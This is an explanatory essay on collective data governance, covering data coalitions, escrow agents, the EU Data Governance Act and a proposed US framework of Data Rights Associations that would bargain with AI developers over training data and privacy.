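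Suppose that in the DNA sale the customer gains 10, relatives lose 15, patients gain 40 and people whom insurers turn away lose 50. The running total goes from 10 to −5, then to 35, and ends at −15. Its sign changes with each group added, but the full total is definite, so the error comes from stopping the count too early. Somebody still has to decide how to weigh a relative's wish for secrecy against a patient's treatment, and Henderson and Prewitt acknowledge that no single coalition is well placed to do this.

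### Making leaks unconvincing

Henderson and Prewitt base their answer to leaks on the fact that data is worth more when a buyer can trust it. They use a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method of showing that a statement is true without revealing anything else. For example, a coalition could use one to assure a member of some fact.

1. The coalition sends Alice a proof of the statement "Either X is true, or I am Alice", where "I" means whoever made the proof.
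2. Alice knows that she didn't make it, so she knows that X is true.
3. Alice shows the proof to Bob. She could have made it herself even if X were false, so it gives Bob no reason to believe X.
4. If the members decide to trust Bob, the coalition makes him a new proof, "Either X is true, or I am Bob".

Alice can still pass on the information, but without the coalition's guarantee. As Henderson and Prewitt say, this helps only where outsiders can't check the facts themselves. A buyer can check an address by going there, or test a batch of browsing records by seeing whether it improves predictions. Bob might also just trust Alice.

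A larger gap is that companies need no guarantee for data they collect themselves, because companies like CVS and Google trust their own sensors and servers. The method therefore gives coalitions no leverage over most data exhaust, which Prewitt wanted to bring under democratic control.

### The escrow agent and Charlie's question

A coalition faces a different problem when an outsider asks to use its data. Existing technology can let the outsider train a model on encrypted records without seeing them, and can add random noise to the answers to make the records harder to reconstruct. But the coalition can't judge where an answer might lead, and the outsider can't judge whether it will be useful, until one of them has seen something the other wants to keep private. Henderson and Prewitt would give the decision to an escrow agent, a neutral human or automated third party that sees both the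 question and the protected data.

In their example, Charlie is in Chicago and asks where he should go on Saturday night. His personal AI model includes the fact that he loves sugary soda, which he wants to keep secret. The best match is a place called Sweet Tooth, but the data comes from a coalition that allows its use only to support healthy eating. If Charlie sees the answer before anyone decides whether this use is allowed, the coalition has lost control of its data. If the coalition sees his question next to the answer, it may guess his weakness for sugar. So only the agent sees both the question and the answer.

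Henderson and Prewitt say that the outcome might depend on what the agent must report to the coalition. If it must report Charlie's name, his question and the answer, it might refuse to run the query, to protect his secret. If it must report only his name and the answer, it might run it, because one visit to Sweet Tooth proves little. But after enough similar answers, the coalition could work out his tastes.

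The agent settles who gets to look first, but the two sides still want different things. If the agent releases the answer, it protects Charlie's secret but sends a soda lover to Sweet Tooth, which the coalition forbids. Henderson and Prewitt don't explain why the agent may override the coalition's rule. If the agent refuses and Charlie knows the rule, he can guess that the best match was unhealthy.

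Because the agent would also know everybody's secrets, Henderson and Prewitt would have it keep a tamper-proof log that regulators or other agents could audit. To address the problem of neighbors A and B, they would also let agents settle conflicts between coalitions. But they concede that agents would need some common rules, since powerful interests could otherwise shop around for the most lenient agent. Someone would have to enforce those rules, so much of the need for a state would remain.

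### Why generative AI seemed to help

Henderson and Prewitt call generative AI models "resounding proof" that the public's contributions have value and power that the public could govern. Before these models, they say, the case for shared decisions about data had received little public attention. The models also made losing control of data more dangerous, since a scammer can imitate a voice from a few seconds of audio. Henderson and Prewitt want escrow agents to inspect the models, check which data they use, and track how much each coalition's data improves them, so that developers pay coalitions fairly.

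The models show that pooled data is valuable. But developers built them without a coalition's permission, so that value gave the public no bargaining power. Without a law, an agent can take part only if developers invite it, and Henderson and Prewitt can only hope that developers will "see it's in their interest" to do so.

### The European Union's Data Governance Act

The Data Governance Act covers non-profit "data altruism organisations" as well as commercial go-betweens. Duncan calls it the first legislation to enable third parties to govern data. It took effect in September 2023, three months after Henderson and Prewitt's report.

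Henderson and Prewitt welcome the new class of go-betweens as "an important step" but object that the Act treats them "as marketplaces, not fiduciaries", and so leaves control of data to individuals. Their point about fiduciaries is wrong, or at least overstated, because the preamble includes a fiduciary duty, which Duncan counts among the Act's notable features. Their objection to individual control holds up better. Duncan reports that people still can't delegate their data rights to go-betweens. So although a go-between may negotiate terms for a group, it can't commit the members to a shared decision.

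Viljoen reported in 2021 that the draft had worried many commentators for the opposite reason, because they thought it would let people hand over rights that were supposed to be inalienable. Hill, Prewitt and Siddarth (2022), in *A Comment on the Data Act, Europe's Bold Proposal for IoT Regulation*, called the final text "somewhat disappointing compared with earlier drafts". They had higher hopes for the then-proposed Data Act, which would let customers obtain the data their connected devices generate and send it to other businesses.

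The Data Governance Act may not last much longer as a separate law. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, which would amend the GDPR, the Data Act and other laws to cut businesses' compliance costs (Rijo, *Explaining Digital Omnibus*, 2026). It would also repeal the Data Governance Act and move much of its content into the Data Act. The member states agreed their position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026), but they still had to negotiate with the European Parliament. On 17 November the German news site netzpolitik.org still described the package as a proposal (*Digitaler Omnibus*), so the Data Governance Act remained in force.

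## Bargaining over AI training data, 2025–2026

In the 2021 essay, Prewitt mentioned AI training in only half a sentence, complaining that companies used data exhaust to "train algorithms that could emulate our intellectual work". Four years later, Prewitt returned to the subject in *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration*, written with university researchers Nicholas Vincent and Hanlin Li (Vincent, Prewitt and Li, 2025).

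### The price of information

The paper starts from an old problem in economics. Information costs almost nothing to copy, so competition pushes its price towards zero, however much it cost to produce. Societies have dealt with this through copyright, secrecy, public research money and monopolies. The effort of extracting anything useful from a mass of published material also gave producers some protection, which AI is removing. Vincent and colleagues argue that once anybody can analyse everything in public, the profits go to whoever has the capital to act on the results. Investors then do best by pooling their money and giving control of it to a few people or AI agents. At the extreme, Vincent and colleagues foresee a "capital singularity", in which financial, informational and market power belongs to a handful of actors or even one.

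The point about copying is standard economics, while the claim about capital is conjecture. Vincent and colleagues acknowledge that whether large pools of capital earn higher returns than small ones has historically been an open question, and they offer no measurements to show that AI will give large pools an advantage. Cheap analysis might equally help a small firm that could never afford analysts.

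In 2021 the essay based its case for coalitions on what one person's data reveals about others. The case now rests on whether journalists, researchers and artists will keep producing work if someone else takes the returns. This revives much of the "data as labor" argument, and it suits AI training because a novelist can object to a company training a model on her books without pay, whatever her data reveals about other people. It is less useful to people whom companies merely observe, although Vincent and colleagues include chatbot users' records in what can be bargained over.

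"A View of the Future of Our Data" proposes that data producers form joint ventures to pool data, negotiate licences and close off the ways companies can train AI without negotiating. Antitrust regulators would publish a "safe harbor", guidance or a rule stating that such ventures are legal, because competitors who agree on a price normally risk breaking the law. Machine-learning researchers would improve estimates of how much a dataset adds to a model, and designers would build controls that let people see and decide how companies use their data.

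AI safety advocates would contribute money and campaigning. Vincent and colleagues argue to them that a race for economic dominance favors whoever sets safety aside, and that outsiders who want to test a powerful model need data it has never seen. They also ask the large technology companies to "embrace" the plan, partly to build trust with customers. That request is the weakest part of the agenda, because a developer that gets its material free has little reason to start paying, and a safe harbor that lets sellers combine doesn't make the developer negotiate with them.

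### Three new rights

*Toward Associational Data Rights* (Cochrane, Prewitt and colleagues, 2026), a framework for legislation published by the Institute for Family Studies in August 2026, would force the buyer to bargain. It begins from the essay's premise that people "co-produce" nearly all data and should share in governing it. Prewitt wrote it with the institute's Daniel Cochrane, Lacey Strahm of the privacy-technology non-profit OpenMined, and Viljoen, whose relational theory had favored public bodies over private bargaining. Much of the text concerns harm to families, from AI companions to phones at the dinner table. Cochrane and colleagues add in an endnote that not every author necessarily endorses every argument, so Viljoen, for example, may not share the paper's view of the iPhone's effect on the birth rate.

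The framework would create three rights. Under the right of digital association, individuals, households, non-profits and small businesses could form or join a Data Rights Association (DRA), the successor to the data coalition. Under the right to collective informational bargaining, companies would have to negotiate in good faith with a qualifying DRA, and any deadlock would go to arbitration. Under the right to fair representation, a DRA's officers would owe its members duties of care, loyalty and disclosure, and members could sue over a breach. The framework is modeled on American labor law, in which each worker has the right to join a union but the employer generally owes its special duties to the union.

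### Getting to the table

A DRA would need a charter and then a certificate. A regulator such as the Federal Trade Commission would grant the charter, much as regulators charter credit unions. The DRA would have to be a non-profit or non-stock corporation that only its members own and govern, and no company subject to bargaining could form or control it. This restores the independence requirement that Prewitt proposed in 2021 and loosened in 2023. The funding rules are less strict. Members' fees could fund a DRA, but so could fees from the companies, perhaps at rates fixed by law, or a continuing equity stake in what the data earns. An equity stake would give the DRA an incentive to have the data used more.

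To compel a particular company to negotiate, the DRA must also show that the company's product affects its members' interests and that it represents enough people. Cochrane and colleagues suggest several alternative thresholds, as examples for lawmakers:

- members from whom the company earns an estimated $1 million a year;
- 25,000 members who each own copyrighted material;
- 25,000 members who have accounts with the company or regularly use its product;
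- 25,000 members whose information the company collects or uses;
- significant and sustained harm to member communities, such as families or schools, that are typical of a larger group;
- a combination of these that reaches 25,000 people.

A DRA would have to renew its certificate periodically by showing that it still qualifies.

These thresholds are low. If a company earns $100 a year from each user, 10,000 members would be enough to meet the revenue threshold. A service with 100 million users could in principle face 4,000 DRAs of 25,000 members each. A certificate also carries over to similar products, so a DRA certified to bargain with OpenAI over ChatGPT could bargain with Anthropic over Claude.

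The framework therefore needs a way to combine DRAs. They could form temporary joint bodies, either to reach a threshold or to negotiate together. If too many wanted to bargain with one company, the company or a large enough share of the DRAs could ask for consolidation. A regulator or neutral third party would then set the number of bargaining units and give the DRAs time to organize themselves into them. If too many DRAs failed to do so, the regulator would put all the interested DRAs into one unit. That unit could ratify a final offer with the support of a majority of its DRAs, or of DRAs representing 75% of the people. Two-thirds of the DRAs in any one size group (small, medium or large) could veto the offer, and several rival offers would then go forward.

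Prewitt covered disputes between overlapping coalitions in one sentence in 2021, so this is an advance. But each stage takes the decision further from the members. They vote in a DRA, the DRA votes in a unit, and the unit may end up before a panel.

### Twenty-five thousand authors and one developer

Cochrane and colleagues mention briefly that authors could form a DRA to win citations and fair pay from AI companies. With invented figures, the process might go like this:

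1. The authors set up a member-run non-profit and obtain a charter.
2. They show the regulator that 25,000 members each own copyrighted material and that a developer's chatbot affects their interests. The regulator certifies the DRA.
3. The DRA can now forbid the developer to use members' works in its products, including its models, until the two sides agree terms.
4. The DRA sends the developer its certificate, a timetable and a request for information, such as which members' books are in the training data. The developer must meet at reasonable times and supply what is relevant, and it may not go behind the DRA's back with offers to individual members.
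5. The talks stall. The authors want $150 each a year and the developer offers $20. Each side submits a final offer, and a neutral panel chooses one.
6. The chosen offer binds both sides. The DRA can demand independent checks on the developer and go to court over a breach.

Final-offer arbitration favors moderate offers. Suppose the panel thinks $100 is fair and picks the closer offer. The authors are $50 away and the developer is $80 away, so the authors win and the developer owes them $3.75 million a year. If they had asked for $200, they would have been $100 away and lost. Real packages are harder to compare because they include terms with no numerical value, such as a citation rule or a limit on imitating a writer's style. Cochrane and colleagues don't say what standard the panel should use to choose.

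The payment would go only to members. Other terms would apply to everyone in the same position if the company could reasonably extend them to all and they served a clear, widely shared interest in privacy or control. Cochrane and colleagues give the example of a ban on passing certain information to data brokers. A promise not to train on unpublished drafts that authors upload for editing would probably also qualify, so authors outside the DRA would get it automatically.

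The DRA and the developer would decide together which terms belong in this category, and both have reasons to keep the list short. With a short list, the developer gives less away and the DRA reserves more benefits for its members, while the authors who stand to lose take no part in the negotiation.

### What replaced the strike

Under the framework, a panel rather than a strike ends a deadlock, and the company may not charge DRA members more or give them worse service for belonging. People could therefore join without risking access to a tool their job depends on. The tradeoff is that an outside panel may make the final decision, which the essay left to a vote of the members. Something like a strike could still happen, since a map app can't direct people whose DRA withholds their location.

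Prewitt wrote in 2021 of "your designated coalition", but a person could join several DRAs, with one set of negotiated terms for each product. A novelist could seek money for her books through one and privacy for her children through another, though she would then have more organisations to monitor. Facebook let users vote on its data policies from 2009 and dropped the scheme in 2012 because few took part. Cochrane and colleagues blame the design, since users could only vote on options that Facebook had written. They suggest software to match people with DRAs by their stated values. That would help with enrolment, but it wouldn't make anyone monitor the officers afterwards.

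Cochrane and colleagues would also change the basic unit of membership from individuals, as in the essay, to families and communities. Individuals could still join a DRA, but so could a household or a church. They describe DRAs as "communities of communities". This accounts for relational data, but it assumes that everyone in a household has the same interests. A teenager who wants to ask a chatbot about something her parents disapprove of would be in the same position as Viljoen's Cara, outvoted by the people closest to her.

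### Weaker terms for outsiders

The framework leaves some room for what Prewitt feared most, that companies would bypass the coalitions and get data from the individuals who charge the least. Non-members would start on the most protective terms that apply to everyone, but they could opt out and accept the company's weaker terms.

Cochrane and colleagues limit the damage by forbidding companies to reward people for taking weaker terms or for staying out of a DRA. Since most people never change a default, and nobody could profit from changing this one, a simple race to the bottom on price looks unlikely. But a company might build a chatbot that remembers everything about its user and offer it only on the weaker terms. If that feature counts as a forbidden reward, the ban would block products that some people want. If it doesn't, the pressure to follow early adopters that Prewitt saw in Gmail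 could return.

A DRA might try to stop this, but it generally couldn't interfere in a company's terms with outsiders unless someone breached its agreement by using data its members had co-produced. Under the framework's theory, people co-produce nearly all data, so a court could read this exception to cover almost everything. If the court read it narrowly, an outsider's DNA sample could still expose a cousin who belongs to a DRA. The problem the essay describes is smaller under this framework than in an open market, but it remains.

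### How much power would the authors have?

An author's books reveal little about other authors, so the members' problem is that a developer can train on other writers' work instead. If enough writers outside the DRA allow training for free, the developer needs the 25,000 members less, which would badly weaken them in an ordinary negotiation. Arbitration helps them because a panel can award a fair price even to people whose refusal would hardly hurt the developer. Their bargaining power would therefore come mostly from the statute.

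Cochrane and colleagues concede that control is far easier to enforce when data is collected than once developers have it and it is "baked into" products. The DRA's right to forbid use might in principle cover an existing model, but removing one author's influence could require expensive retraining. For old books, money is the more realistic remedy, and lawsuits have produced some without any DRA. Mills (2026), in *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist*, puts the settlement in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, approved in July 2026, at $1.5 billion. Authors have more control over work they haven't published yet.

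Fair use is the American doctrine that permits some copying without permission. If training is fair use, a developer that obtained its copies lawfully needs no licence from authors. On 29 September 2026 the Third Circuit became the first US appeals court to rule on the question, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win*. It found for Thomson Reuters against Ross Intelligence, a start-up that had used material derived from Westlaw's case summaries to build a legal search tool. But the court stressed that this was not a generative AI case, Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports. Two district court rulings from June 2025, on Anthropic and Meta, were limited to the facts of each case, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records*. Giella (2026) reports in *How the next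 Congress will tackle AI copyright questions* that in September 2026 the Justice Department backed OpenAI's defence in a copyright case.

A DRA law would make this uncertainty matter less, because authors' right to withhold would come from the statute rather than copyright. Cochrane and colleagues want both Congress and the states to legislate. A state law might not be enough for authors, though, since federal copyright law overrides state rights equivalent to those it grants.

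Developers could also avoid bargaining with the authors by replacing members' novels with synthetic data, which is text from a model that had learned from those novels. Vincent and colleagues observe that AI labs already seek to train on the output of other companies' leading models. Under the framework's theory, the authors co-produced the synthetic text too, but tracing 25,000 people's share of it would be very hard. Generated text can't report next week's council meeting, so local journalists have more to withhold than novelists do.

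Finally, a DRA law would need to reach developers abroad. Wyber (2026), in *Apply AI?*, notes that most training relevant to copyright takes place outside Europe, where a European rule about training may not apply. A law can avoid this problem by attaching the duty to the sale of a model. Open Future's *Sharing the Value of AI training* (2026) proposes paying creators collectively through a mechanism built on the EU's copyright and market-access law. An American DRA law could similarly bind anyone who serves American users. It would do little about a foreign developer that sells nothing in the country and posts its model for others to download.

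### Voluntary licences and the bills in Congress

A British scheme is close to the DRA in Prewitt's essay, but it is voluntary. The Copyright Licensing Agency (CLA) has been working with bodies that represent publishers and authors to develop a collective licence for text. Rightsholders opt in, and AI companies pay a fee to use the works for training, fine-tuning and retrieval, in which a system looks up text while it answers. The CLA planned to launch the licence in the third quarter of 2025 but moved the date to 2026. Its lawyer Serena Dederding told the UK Parliament that direct deals tend to be between the larger developers and the larger publishers, which leaves many creators out. The collective licence is meant to fix this by pooling small sellers.

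In the CLA's account of a government consultation, 88% of online responses supported requiring licences in all cases, and 3% backed the government's preferred exception for data mining. These figures reflect the views of people who chose to respond, and don't show that any developer will pay. On 12 November 2026, Deck's *Yahoo becomes first licensee of “Spotify-like” collective AI content licensing model* described a different kind of licence, a collective one that pays publishers according to how an AI product uses their content in its answers. Having a first licensee is an early sign of demand, but the licence covers content that the product looks up, which the buyer needs repeatedly, so it is little evidence of what developers would pay for training.

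Writers may not be paid even when their work is successfully licensed. Rijo (2026), in *AI licensing fees may bypass creators, University of Amsterdam paper argues*, points out that the fees go to rightsholders, who may be publishers. Similarly, under the framework, authors who have signed away their copyright wouldn't count towards the 25,000 copyright owners, though they might qualify as people whose information the developer uses.

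No federal law in the United States requires developers to bargain over training data. Giella reports that in March 2026 the White House suggested Congress consider letting rightsholders negotiate collectively without antitrust liability, in a system it described as voluntary. This is close to the safe harbor Vincent and colleagues wanted. The same month, the European Parliament asked the Commission to make voluntary collective licensing easier, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Collective Licensing for Gen AI Training*. Neither proposal would require developers to bargain.

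The AI Accountability and Personal Data Protection Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced on 21 July 2025, would instead let people sue companies that used their data, including for AI training, without express prior consent. It would also stop companies from using contract terms to force those claims into private arbitration, according to AGORA's *S2367 AI Accountability and Personal Data Protection Act 2025*. The bill has not passed. Modern Action, a site that follows legislation, lists its latest action as referral to the Senate Judiciary Committee, and on 26 November 2026 Giella still listed it only as introduced. Unless it passes before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. A narrower bill, which would limit the use of minors' data for AI training, has got further. The Senate Commerce Committee approved it in August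 after removing individuals' right to sue, according to EPIC's *Senate Commerce Committee Advances Youth AI Privacy Act* (2026).

The Hawley–Blumenthal bill relies on individual consent, so a developer could still obtain permissions cheaply, one person at a time. But if people had a right to refuse that they could enforce in court, 25,000 authors could pool their rights and let a single negotiator represent them, which would give them bargaining power even before Congress created a DRA.
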